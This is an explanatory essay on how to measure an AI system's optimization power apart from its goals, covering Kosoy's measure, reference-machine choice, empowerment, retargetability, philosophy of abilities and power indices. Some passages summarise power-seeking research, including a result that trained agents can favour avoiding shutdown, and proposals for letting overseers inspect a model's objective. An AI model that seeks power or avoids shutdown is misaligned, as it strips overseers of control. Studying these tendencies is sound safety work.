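The subtraction prevents a system from scoring well on a goal made to fit its behaviour. Any behaviour, even a rock's, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving exactly that way. But a goal that spells out 5,000 bits of behaviour is itself about 5,000 bits long, so g is about zero. Suppose instead that the same behaviour does well at a goal that takes 300 bits to state, with beliefs that take another 200, and that no program shorter than 5,000 bits could do as well. Then g is 4,500. The behaviour is much more complicated than the goal it serves, which is good evidence that the system has a goal.

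If the goal and the beliefs are fixed, this is nearly Yudkowsky's measure, as Kosoy noted. It scores policies instead of outcomes, and its baseline halves a policy's probability for each extra bit in the policy's program.

The coin-guarding system should do better here than under Yudkowsky's formula. A short program can keep one coin from landing heads, so that goal gives a low g. But the measurer may choose another goal, such as being as certain as possible that the coin is gone, and very few short programs could match the system at that, so its engineering counts toward its score. Skill that the policy would never use doesn't count. If a brilliant system would stay idle in every situation, a very short program can do the same, so no choice of goal gives the system a high score. An observer can use Kosoy's measure to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal and how hard that goal is to pursue,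 but the measure doesn't answer the 2012 objection.

### How much each goal should count

A system's average score over many goals depends on how the goals are weighted. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, X0 to X7, and one system can bring about X0, X1, X2 or X3, while another can bring about only X6 or X7. If all strict rankings of the outcomes are weighted equally, the first system averages 2.34 bits and the second 1.68. But if the ranking that runs from X7 as best to X0 as worst gets more than about 22% of the weight, and the rest is split equally among the other rankings, the second system has the higher average. One of Taylor's readers remarked that two agents can control the same number of bits of the world but quite different parts of it.

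Treating all goals alike can still favor one system over another, depending on how the measurer divides up the outcomes. Suppose one system can choose among X0 to X3 and another can reach only X7. If the measurer draws a separate reward for each outcome uniformly from 0 to 1, as in the one-choice version of POWER, the best reward available to the first system averages 0.8 and the second system's averages 0.5. If she instead lists ten slightly different versions of X7, and the second system can choose among them, its average rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, which is higher than the first system's.

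Taylor compares this to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on what "random" means. Similarly, a goal that is ordinary in one description of the world can be peculiar in another. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics watching an agent with a randomly chosen goal about quantum states. To them, it might seem to have a strange and very specific passion for certain arrangements of matter, which are in fact quantum computers.

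Universal intelligence does not fully escape this problem. It weights environments by program length, which depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator, so Legg and Hutter called program length nearly independent of the machine. But their formula uses the length as an exponent, so a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

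In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They describe an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, and another to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight and share the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the same proportions as the old machine. Every agent that opens with the right action then scores above 0.999, and those that open with the wrong one score below 0.001. If two agents scored 0.6 and 0.4 on the old machine, and only the weaker one opens with the right action, the stronger agent now scores 0.0006 and the weaker one 0.9994.

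AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is too demanding for any real computer, but it gets the highest possible score on the machine that defines it. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to 0 on another machine, while the best agents score close to 1. They also prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, gets arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. That machine puts most of the weight on an environment that permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from the favoured policy. For agents with a fixed lifespan, they found a machine on which all policies get the same score. Hutter helped invent the score, but he and Leike conclude that it is entirely subjective.

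The obvious objection is that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but no one has managed to define a natural one. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over all machines based on how easily they can simulate each other, but no such distribution exists.

Another option is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone must then choose the standard. Judging by their figures, the rule would probably also accept machines it should exclude. A machine can be rigged so that AIXI keeps following a favoured policy as long as it expects that policy to earn more than 0.001. Running the standard machine's programs on the rigged one takes only 10 extra bits. The other direction takes roughly as many extra bits as the length of the favoured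 policy plus some overhead, and a policy such as "do nothing" is very short.

A measurer could also require symmetry, for example by giving each environment the same weight as a copy with high and low rewards swapped. Leike and Hutter mention symmetry as a way to fix a random agent's score at 1/2. In environments that never end, an agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly 1/2 whatever it does, so the measurer can no longer choose weights that favour doing nothing. She can still favour one way of responding to rewards over another. Suppose an environment opens with a reward of 1, after which going left leads to heaven and going right leads to hell. The swapped copy opens with a reward of 0, after which left leads to hell and right leads to heaven. If this pair gets nearly all the weight, an agent that goes left after a 1 and right after a 0 scores close to 1, and an agent that does the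 opposite scores close to 0.

Kosoy prefers her measure partly because changing machines moves its score by at most a constant number of bits. Her standard starting point for beliefs also halves a world's weight for every extra bit in its program, but it affects the score only through a penalty in bits. A 10-bit translator therefore changes that penalty by about 10 bits at most, instead of multiplying part of the score by 1,024. An agent that expects hell for every departure from one policy also receives a penalty for that belief. Changing machines could still reorder agents with similar scores, but not agents whose scores differ by more than the constant can account for. The drawback is that her measure doesn't cover goals the system isn't pursuing.

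Simplicity may be the wrong basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is a good case for rejecting it, at least for measuring capacity, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe. It doesn't follow that a goal matters more because a shorter program can state it, and the goals people care about, such as running a hospital well, need long descriptions. There is also a serious practical drawback, since no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a test on it is not straightforward.

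McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether any choice of reward is less arbitrary than the others, and proposes a quantity called intervention complexity as that reward. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) agrees that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but denies that this ability is a single capacity that anyone can summarize without making arbitrary choices.

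Some comparisons don't need weights. If one system does at least as well as another on every goal, its average score is at least as high under any weighting. The versatile contented agent can bring about everything the limited one can and more, so if it chooses well, it scores at least as high whatever the weights are.

Turner and colleagues extend this to systems whose options don't overlap. They take any weighting of goals and consider every way of relabelling the states, so that a reward for one state becomes a reward for another. If one position offers a copy of all the useful options of another, plus some more, it has less POWER in at most half of the relabelled versions. For example, compare the system that can reach X0 to X3 with the one that can reach X6 and X7. The ranking from X7 down to X0 favours the second system. But across all the ways of shuffling the labels, each of the six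 outcomes ranks highest equally often, so the system with four options can reach the best outcome in two thirds of the shuffles.

That is a sound reason to expect more options to be better when nothing is known about the goal. It is a weaker reason when something is known, because counting relabelled versions treats them all as equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that some are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A hospital choosing between two systems knows roughly which goals it will give them. It should weight those goals by how often they will come up and how much they matter, and publish each system's score on each goal so that a buyer with different priorities can recalculate the total.

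## Whether a system's goal can be changed while its ability stays fixed

The 2012 objection relies on the claim that the agent would have been very effective if it had preferred more. Whether this claim is definitely true or false depends on what else changes along with the preference. For example, the versatile contented agent moves from X3 to X4 and is happy to stop there. We could imagine changing only its goal, so that it wants X7, or we could imagine the agent its designers would have built if they had wanted X7. They might have given that agent more training and better tools, so its success would be weak evidence of what the existing agent can do.

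### From a planner to a ball in a valley

Whether a system could achieve a different goal is clearest for a planner that reads its goal from a separate input. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes a robot that moves a vase to a location stored in a few memory registers. If someone changes those registers, the same robot carries the vase somewhere else. Entering a shelf's position would therefore test whether the robot could have put the vase there.

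A chess program such as Stockfish is harder to judge. It searches through possible moves, and the search would work for almost any goal. But it plays so well because it also has specialized rules for judging who is winning, and tables of solved endgames. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at move 40, the search would still work, but the rules for judging who is winning would be little help, and someone would have to compute new tables. The program would be poor at its new goal at first, but might be excellent after retraining.

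A LessWrong commenter who made this argument about Stockfish expected it to apply widely, because methods that exploit the structure of one task can be far faster than general ones. In the commenter's example, sorting ten items by shuffling them at random until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. Even people, who can pursue almost any goal, are much better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. Another commenter agreed that specialized systems have this advantage, but replied that the most consequential AI systems will be general.

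Natural selection has no separately stored goal, but the same mechanism can take a population in a new direction when the environment changes which traits help organisms reproduce. In an argument with Tim Tyler over whether water flowing downhill is an optimization process, another commenter said that water lacks this "retargetability". The commenter couldn't see how to change "downhill" in a similar way, but was open to making an exception for iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath. Tyler answered that he knew of no standard definition of optimization that required retargetability, and that flowing water can find the low point of any surface someone builds.

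Even in natural selection, it is hard to change the goal without changing anything else. Colder winters favour thicker fur, but they also make survival harder, and the population is still adapted to the old climate.

A thermostat has a dial, so changing its target from 18 to 22 degrees is easy. But the dial covers only temperatures. The thermostat has no humidity sensor, and adding one would make it a different device, so nobody can say how well it would control humidity if that were its goal. Flint says that no microscopic change will generally make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. He puts a tree in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

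### Flint's definition, tried on a small program

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint looks mainly at how well the system recovers from disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky looked at how improbable the final state was. Separately, a system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different set of target states while leaving it an optimizing system.

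His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1, calculates which way to adjust the guess, takes a small step and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program will still arrive at 1.414.

The program is also retargetable, up to a point. If you change the 2 to a 3 in the line that calculates the adjustment, it finds the square root of 3. If you change it to 1,000, the guesses go from 1 to about 5, 24, 64, −716 and 1.5 million, and never settle, because the step size of 0.001 is too large for any number above 250. With a step size of 0.0001, the program finds the square root of 1,000.

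The original program would have found the square root of 1,000 if whoever changed its goal could also adjust its step size, but not if only the goal changed. Neither way of changing the goal is wrong, but a measurer has to choose one before scoring the program.

### The formal definition

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability mathematically. They treat a decision-maker as a function that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and gives the probability p of choosing an outcome from a given set. In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost (set A), or escape and end up with an apple or a cherry (set B). The function is retargetable from A to B if there is a single way of shuffling the parameter, φ, such that for every θ:

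if p(B | θ) < p(A | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

Suppose Pac-Man maximizes utility and values the ghost at 10, the apple at 5 and the cherry at 0. He chooses the ghost, which kills him. If the utilities of the ghost and the apple are swapped, he chooses the apple. The same swap turns every set of utilities that favours death into one that favours fruit.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" proves that if a function is retargetable from A to B, at least as many shuffled versions of any parameter favour B as favour A. Earlier work on POWER also counted relabelled goals, but it assumed optimal agents. This result covers many other kinds of decision-maker.

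This definition is too weak to answer the 2012 objection. Turner and Tadepalli count a Pac-Man who picks one of the three outcomes at random as retargetable, because he never favours death over fruit and so meets the condition trivially. A Pac-Man who always takes the apple, whatever his utilities, would pass for the same reason. Neither would become more likely to reach an outcome if it became his goal. Their example of a function that fails always chooses the ghost. The definition works for showing which outcomes are more common across parameters, but someone measuring capacity needs to know whether the system would pursue each new goal well.

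She also has to decide which new goals to consider. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the theory to goals compatible with an agent's training. An agent can visit a shutdown state only once, but it can collect rewards from some other states repeatedly. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states can turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. Considering only goals compatible with training makes sense if she wants to know what an existing training process might have produced, but it's less useful if she worries that someone will deliberately install a goal that training would never have produced.

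### How large a change to allow

A commenter on *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, Hubinger's 2020 post on comparing a system's scores across goals, suggested also measuring how hard it is to retarget the system. Someone doing this would report how much optimization power the system can direct towards various goals for each size of change they allow.

Here is a hypothetical report for three systems, with scores averaged over every strict ranking of the eight outcomes. The planner can bring about any outcome. The specialist always produces the same outcome until someone retrains it. A day of retraining lets it choose among four.

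| Largest change allowed | Planner | Specialist | Ball in a valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 bits | 1.09 bits | 1.09 bits |
| A few bytes of memory | 3.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| A day of retraining | 3.00 | 2.34 | 1.09 |
| Complete rebuilding | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The useful information is in the rows between the first and the last. In the first row, nothing responds to the goal, so the result doesn't depend on ability. The last row's result doesn't depend on the original system, since anyone allowed to rebuild it completely can replace the ball with a planner.

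This kind of report also helps with a disagreement in the comments on the same post, about a program that has its goal written into its source code but would work equally well with any other goal. One reader thought the program shouldn't count as equally good at all goals, even if a programmer could easily make it so. Reporting the size of the change would show that the program is inflexible as it stands and that very little work would fix it.

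Counting altered bytes can be misleading, though, because a tiny change can take months to find. Flint notes that many small changes to a robot would leave it inert, so someone who wants to redirect it has to know which registers to alter.

A change can also add ability. New coordinates for the vase only state the goal, so the robot must already have the skill to move it there. New endgame tables for the chess program would be much longer than the sentence "keep as many pawns as possible", and most of the extra length would be knowledge the program didn't have. A short program could generate the tables, but it would need a lot of computation. The measurer should therefore count computing time as well as length, and be suspicious of any change that requires much more of either than stating the goal does.

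### Splitting a model into a goal and a procedure

Retargeting would be straightforward if every system had one part that held its goal and another that worked out how to achieve it. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger proposes looking for this division in AI models. He describes splitting a model into a "value-laden piece", its objective, and a "value-neutral piece", its optimization procedure. The purpose is safety, since an overseer could then check that the objective is acceptable and that the procedure doesn't favour some objectives over others.

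He calls a procedure value-neutral if people with different goals could all use it without any of them gaining an advantage over the others. To test this, he calculates how much the procedure helps each goal compared with doing nothing, then takes the standard deviation of these gains. He later did the same with scores in bits in the 2020 post.

One commenter pointed out that some goals are much easier to advance than others. Any competent procedure helps someone who wants paperclips and does nothing for someone who wants perpetual motion machines, so the procedure will look biased toward paperclips. Hubinger's 2020 measure reduces this problem by comparing how well the system does on each goal with how well the other available actions would do.

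Another commenter didn't expect optimization and objectives to separate cleanly, and wasn't sure that value-neutral optimization made sense apart from the agent's environment. A third suspected that a system's supposedly neutral part would lack some of what other goals require, because the system pursues only its own. Hubinger agreed that some procedures work better for some goals, but didn't think the problem was that bad. He was thinking of procedures such as predicting which action will produce the most value and then taking it.

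That procedure is itself neutral, but it relies on a model of the world, and what a system learns about the world often depends on what it wants. Someone who is happy watching television at home may reason very well but know very little about running a hospital. If the measurer changes this person's goal to running a hospital well and leaves their knowledge alone, they will run it badly. If she also gives them a hospital manager's knowledge, she is no longer measuring the same person. The coin-guarding AI system is an easier case because it has already learned how to engineer a star, which would be useful for many other goals.

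### People who can't bring themselves to try

Philosophers have long argued about whether someone who would succeed if they tried is therefore able to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the term "conditional analysis" for the view that a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. David Hume described liberty in similar terms in 1748, as a power to act or not according to what we will. The 2012 objection has much the same form, with "wanted" in place of "tried".

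In 1968 Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample in which someone offers him a bowl of small red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would. But he can't choose to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional is true even though he seems to lack the ability to take one.

Donald Davidson suggested replacing "tried" with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable. This doesn't help, because the aversion prevents the desire too. In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person can do something if trying some "practically available" action would achieve it. That gives the right answer about the sweets only if taking one isn't practically available, and they don't explain what makes an action available.

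Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith instead treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck. Likewise, a gymnast on a rocking boat can still have the ability to do a handstand.

*Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) tests this view on Betty, who is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm, she would no longer be in a coma, so presumably she would succeed. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. On his account, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that nailing a ball to a wall doesn't seem to make its rubber any less bouncy.

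For Vihvelin, whether Betty can raise her arm depends partly on how the coma works. If it has disabled the mechanism that raises her arm, she has lost the ability. If the mechanism is intact and the coma only prevents her from trying, we can truthfully say either that she can raise her arm but can't try to, or that she can't raise it, depending on what we want to know. Vetter and Jaster think this leaves out something important. They imagine a coma that leaves every mental mechanism intact but prevents any mental state from starting one. Betty could then have everything she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head, except a way to begin. In one important sense she can't do the sum, because having an ability includes being able to start.

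Suppose the versatile contented agent can't form a preference for X7, however long it reflects. To predict what it will do if left alone, we can treat it like Lehrer with the sweets, since an agent that can never want X7 won't pursue it. But while nobody else can do Betty's trying for her, an operator may be able to give the agent a new goal. If so, its inability to form the preference itself is no protection, and what matters is that the mechanism is intact. Ability in the sense of having an intact mechanism also best fits the 2012 objection, since the commenter was asking what the agent could do with preferences it doesn't have.

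Vihvelin adds that the conditional must describe what trying would cause, without assuming a different past that would have led the person to try. Betty's conditional may seem true only because we imagine that she woke up first. Similarly, a measurer who imagines an agent that wants X7 shouldn't also imagine the longer training that might have led it to want X7.

### When wanting produces the ability

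Even a correctly causal conditional can be misleading, because wanting something often makes people able to get it. Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds after years of wanting to run fast. Suppose he had an identical twin with the same natural talent who never cared about running. The twin might have matched Bolt if he had wanted to run fast since childhood, but he would lose if he first wanted it on the starting line.

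The philosophers Vetter and Jaster describe a dead wire attached to a device that would switch it on if anyone touched it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it has no disposition to conduct now, because the touch itself would create that disposition. An agent that would learn a skill as soon as it wanted something that required the skill is like that wire. It would succeed if it wanted to, but it doesn't have the skill yet.

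Suppose an agent is content with X4 and can currently bring about only X3 and X4, but it learns quickly. An operator gives it the goal of reaching X7. An hour later, a test that averages over every strict ranking of the eight outcomes gives 1.68 bits. The agent spends a year studying, earning money and acquiring tools, until it can bring about all eight outcomes and the same test gives 3.00 bits. If the operator had not changed its goal, the agent would have spent the year at X4 and still averaged 1.68 bits.

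The lower figure is the right one for someone worried about what a thief could do with the agent this afternoon, while the higher figure matters more to someone who plans to run it for a year with a new goal. But the higher figure also depends on what the agent has a chance to learn during that year. It might learn nothing in a locked room, even though its talent for learning would be the same.

An agent's past preferences help determine its present skills and resources. Two agents that began with equal talent may now differ widely because one was ambitious and the other wasn't, and swapping their goals today doesn't undo that. A measurer can make her score independent of what an agent wants now, but the score will still reflect the effects of what it wanted before. She could compare the agents as they were at the start, but then she would be measuring their potential to develop, which may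 be very different from what either can do now.

### What the measurer must specify

To make a claim about what a system would do with another goal testable, the measurer should say which goals she would substitute and exactly what she would replace to do so. For the chess program, she might replace only the rule that defines success, or the endgame tables as well. She should also limit how much working time, computation or other scarce resources the change may use.

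The measurer must then list what stays the same outside the system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Jane knows how to ride a bike, but her bike has been stolen. Whether she can ride depends on whether we take the theft into account. David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer developed the view that the context of a conversation settles which facts count. A published score has no such context, so the measurer has to write the facts down. An AI system's score could change greatly depending on whether it keeps its internet access, its money and its permission to run other programs.

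Finally, the measurement depends on when the goal is swapped and how long the system then has to act. Alongside Hubinger's proposal to split models, a commenter described a maze with two one-way doors, each leading to half of the possible destinations. Before the agent goes through either door, it can reach any destination it is given as a goal. If the measurer waits to swap the goal until it has gone through the left door, the agent will fail at every goal on the right, although it is just as good at navigating mazes as before.

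## Counting what a system can bring about without using goals

Someone who tests a system on a new goal has to specify what they replace, how much work the change may take, and what stays the same. They could avoid this by ignoring goals and counting the outcomes the system can bring about.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of what a system can bring about that doesn't depend on its goals. They noticed that many things animals and people seek increase what they can do. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, and money gives a person more options. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough in strategy when they started counting how many moves a position left them.

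Counting moves isn't enough, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several. The three researchers turned instead to channel capacity, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Imagine that a system tries to send a message through its choice of actions, and that a sensor reading some steps later is all the receiver sees. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that can get through:

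empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is the later sensor reading. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits the reading reveals about the actions. It depends on how often the system uses each sequence, so the formula uses the distribution p(a) that maximizes it.

Suppose a system pulls a lever with eight positions. If the lever always goes where the system puts it, the final position reveals which of eight actions the system took, so the system's empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Adding twelve more actions that lead to the same eight positions doesn't change this. If the lever is stuck, empowerment is 0 bits. It is also 0 if every pull sends the lever to a random position, because the lever moves but the system's choice of action doesn't affect where it ends up.

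Now suppose that the lever lands correctly 90% of the time and otherwise goes to one of the other seven positions at random. Each wrong position then has a probability of 1/70. Even someone who knows which action the system took is uncertain where the lever will land, by

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 70 = 0.75 bits

When all eight positions are used equally often, the reading carries 3 bits, of which 0.75 come from the slipping. Empowerment is the remaining 2.25 bits.

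That is as much as about 4.8 perfectly reliable positions would give, but the comparison holds only over many pulls. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that a channel's capacity describes what it can carry over repeated uses, when a sender can spread a message across them and correct errors. On a single pull, the lever still slips one time in ten.

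Empowerment depends on where a system is and on what it can sense. Klyubin and his colleagues simulated an agent on a grid with a beacon at the centre. The agent takes four steps and then senses which of several nearby points has the strongest signal. They used an evolutionary search to arrange up to 20 such points for each starting place. For an agent starting at the beacon, the best arrangement gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, the most that 20 points allow. For one starting 20 cells east and 20 cells north of the beacon, it gave only 2.81 bits, because four steps don't change much from that far away.

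The next table compares empowerment with the highest score that Yudkowsky's formula allows for each system's own goal, using the eight equally likely outcomes.

| System | Highest ranking score | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Content with X4 to X7, can bring about all eight | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Content with X4 to X7, can bring about X3 or X4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Indifferent to everything, can bring about all eight | 0 bits | 3 bits |
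| Wants X7, always produces X7 | 3 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment distinguishes the two contented agents without referring to what they want. It also gives a score to the indifferent agent, which the utility-based measures couldn't handle. The last row shows a system that gets exactly what it wants and has no other options. Garrabrant's "disturbance" also ignores goals, but it measures how much a system changed the world rather than how much it could change it.

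### A planner, a die and a safe

The lever scores 3 bits whether a skilled planner moves it or someone rolls an eight-sided die and follows the result, because the formula replaces the system's own way of choosing with whichever distribution sends the most information. In a later introduction, also called *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani explain that an agent using the measure only calculates how it could affect the world and doesn't act on the distribution in the formula.

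Empowerment doesn't account for whether an agent knows which actions lead to which outcomes. Suppose one code in a million opens a safe, and the owner knows the code but a thief doesn't. Both have an empowerment of 1 bit, because entering the right code half the time and a wrong one otherwise would transmit 1 bit through whether the door opens. POWER has the same problem with lottery tickets unless the measurer adjusts it for skill.

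*Active Inference* (2026) offers a partial remedy by distinguishing objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of each action, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. The thief thinks every code has the same one-in-a-million chance, so he expects his choice of code to make no difference. His subjective empowerment is therefore 0, while the owner's is 1 bit. But a thief who is certain of the wrong code also gets 1 bit, so anyone using this measure would need to check whether the agent's beliefs are true.

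An agent can have true beliefs about what each action does and still lack skill. White has 20 possible first moves in chess, and a beginner who knows the rules can predict the exact board after each of them. Over one move, the beginner and Kasparov therefore both have log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, of either kind.

A measurer might try to account for skill by counting only the actions a system would really take. *Active Inference* notes that having an objective or a preference reduces the distributions of actions available to an agent, and so reduces its empowerment. If the versatile contented agent always moves to X4, its empowerment would fall from 3 bits to 0. So the score ignores skill when the actions can vary freely, and fixing them makes it depend on preferences again.

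She could avoid this problem by treating the goal as the message. She picks one of the eight outcomes at random, gives it to the system as its goal, and measures how much information the result carries about that goal. A planner that always succeeds scores 3 bits and the die scores 0. This is a good test, but it puts goals back into the measure, along with every question about how to change a system's goals.

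Empowerment therefore measures the capacities that the 2012 commenter mentioned, but not how effectively a system uses them.

### When only the number of options counts

Economists reached a similar measure from a different direction. They wanted to compare sets of options, or menus, by how much freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) assumed that "offers at least as much freedom as" is a consistent ordering of menus, and added three conditions:

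- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- A menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare, and neither does removing an option from both.

They proved that only one ordering meets these conditions. A menu offers more freedom exactly when it has more options.

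The proof first shows that menus of equal size tie. Menus with one option tie by the first condition. Suppose all menus with n options tie, and let A and B be two menus with n + 1 options each. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two menus with n options, which tie, so A and B tie by the third condition. If they share nothing, replacing one option in A with one from B gives a third menu that shares an option with each. This menu ties with both, so A ties with B.

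The last step is to show that an extra option always raises a menu's rank. The second condition establishes this for one option against two. Adding further options to both menus, one at a time, extends the result to menus of any size. Since all menus of the same size tie, every larger menu ranks above every smaller one.

When systems control their outcomes perfectly, the theorem and empowerment rank them in the same order. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states that perfect control over N distinguishable states gives an empowerment of log₂ N bits, which depends only on N and increases with it. Anyone who accepts the three conditions for reliable options must therefore rank such systems by their empowerment.

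Pattanaik and Xu themselves called simple counting a "naive principle", and the third condition is the easiest to doubt. Under the first condition, a person who can travel only by train and a person who can travel only in a blue car are equally free. If both also get the use of identical red cars, the third condition implies that they are still equally free, although one can now choose between a train and a car while the other can choose only the colour of a car.

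In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compared the counting rule with others, including one based on the range that the options cover. A thermostat that offers 18, 19 or 20 degrees ranks higher by counting than one that offers 10 or 30, but lower by range. Measuring range requires a distance between outcomes. Temperatures already have one, but for a train and two cars, someone must first decide which differences between them matter.

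### What the options are worth

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that counting ignores how good the options are. He argued that three options a person has reason to value can't give her the same freedom as three she would dread. In his view, judging how much freedom a set of options gives her involves asking what she would have reason to choose.

Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, quotes Sen as holding that freedom concerns what a person can do, not just what she does or the utility she gets from it. Sen wanted to consider preferences in addition to the options, which is hard to do consistently. Suppose we rank one menu above another only if it has more options and a better best option, and call it a tie if these two criteria conflict. An agent ranks the eight outcomes from X0 up to X7 and considers three menus.

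| Menu | Number of options | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| X0, X1, X2, X3 | 4 | X3 |
| X6, X7 | 2 | X7 |
| X0, X1, X2 | 3 | X2 |

The first menu ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, yet the first ranks above the third. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* studies Sen's suggestion in general and finds that the combined ranking is fully consistent only if the person's own preferences already follow the ranking by freedom. Otherwise, strict preferences between menus can still be consistent, as they are here, but ties can't be.

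*Notes on Effective Freedom* replaces a person's single ranking with a collection of rankings she might come to have. If the collection contains only one ranking, only the best option on each menu matters. Other collections yield Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, which ranks menus the same way as averaging over every strict ranking with equal weights. Someone who thinks some goals matter more than others therefore has a reason to reject the counting rule.

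Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known argument for leaving desires out of the definition of freedom. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he argued that if freedom meant satisfying desires, a person could become freer by getting rid of them. A tyrant could then free his subjects by training them to want what they already have. Braham gives the similar example of a slave whose preferences always match his master's, so the slave gets everything he wants but may have no power at all.

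This is close to the 2012 objection, but the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent that wants only X7 can bring about any of the eight outcomes, then takes a pill that makes it content with anything from X4 up. Results that would have disappointed it now satisfy it, so a measure based on satisfaction can only rise, but its highest possible optimization power falls from 3 bits to 1. The pill hasn't changed what the agent can do, so its empowerment stays at 3 bits.

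Sen and Berlin can both be right. Sen needs some judgement of what options are worth, and Berlin's argument only rules out basing that judgement on the person's actual desires. For example, a doctor can judge that being able to walk would be valuable to a patient who has come to accept being bedridden.

### Power in voting

Political scientists had the same dispute about committees. A power index measures how much each voter can affect the result under a voting rule. A voter's score on the Banzhaf index is the share of the groups of supporters it could belong to in which its support is decisive. Suppose a federal government needs the consent of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. The government could belong to four groups and is decisive in three, so it scores 3/4. Each province could also belong to four, but is decisive only when it alone joins the government, so it scores 1/4.

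Critics thought 1/4 was too high. A province will accept almost nothing from the government for its consent, because otherwise the government will go to the other province. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén concluded that the provinces' votes give them practically no power. They and others proposed indices that account for what the voters want and how they would bargain.

Braham and Holler (2005) replied in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that such an index doesn't measure power. In the version of the paper in Braham's dissertation, they define power as an ability to affect outcomes and argue, for three reasons, that a measure of someone's ability must leave out that person's own preferences.

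Being unwilling to do something isn't the same as being unable to do it. Robinson Crusoe has a laptop on his island and can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner and will always choose to read, but he can still watch the opera. Similarly, a province that would never refuse the government's offer is still able to refuse it.

The second concerns desires that a person can't form. If Crusoe had a phobia so severe that he could never choose the opera, Braham and Holler would remove it from his list of options. He would then be playing a different game from a Crusoe who merely finds the opera dull. Within a given list, preferences still have no role.

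The third is that a person can have an ability without using it. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and the US Congress has the power to override a veto even if the president never vetoes anything. Braham and Holler conclude that power lies in the "game form", which includes the players, their options and the rules that turn choices into results, but not the players' preferences. They accept that preferences help predict how people will use power and how much it is worth to them.

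In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) pointed out that engineers use the Banzhaf formula, under another name, to rate how much each part matters to a machine's reliability. Unlike the parts of a machine, voters anticipate each other. What one player can bring about depends on what the others will do, which often depends on what they think the first player wants. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What he could buy with his oil money depended on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and machine parts.

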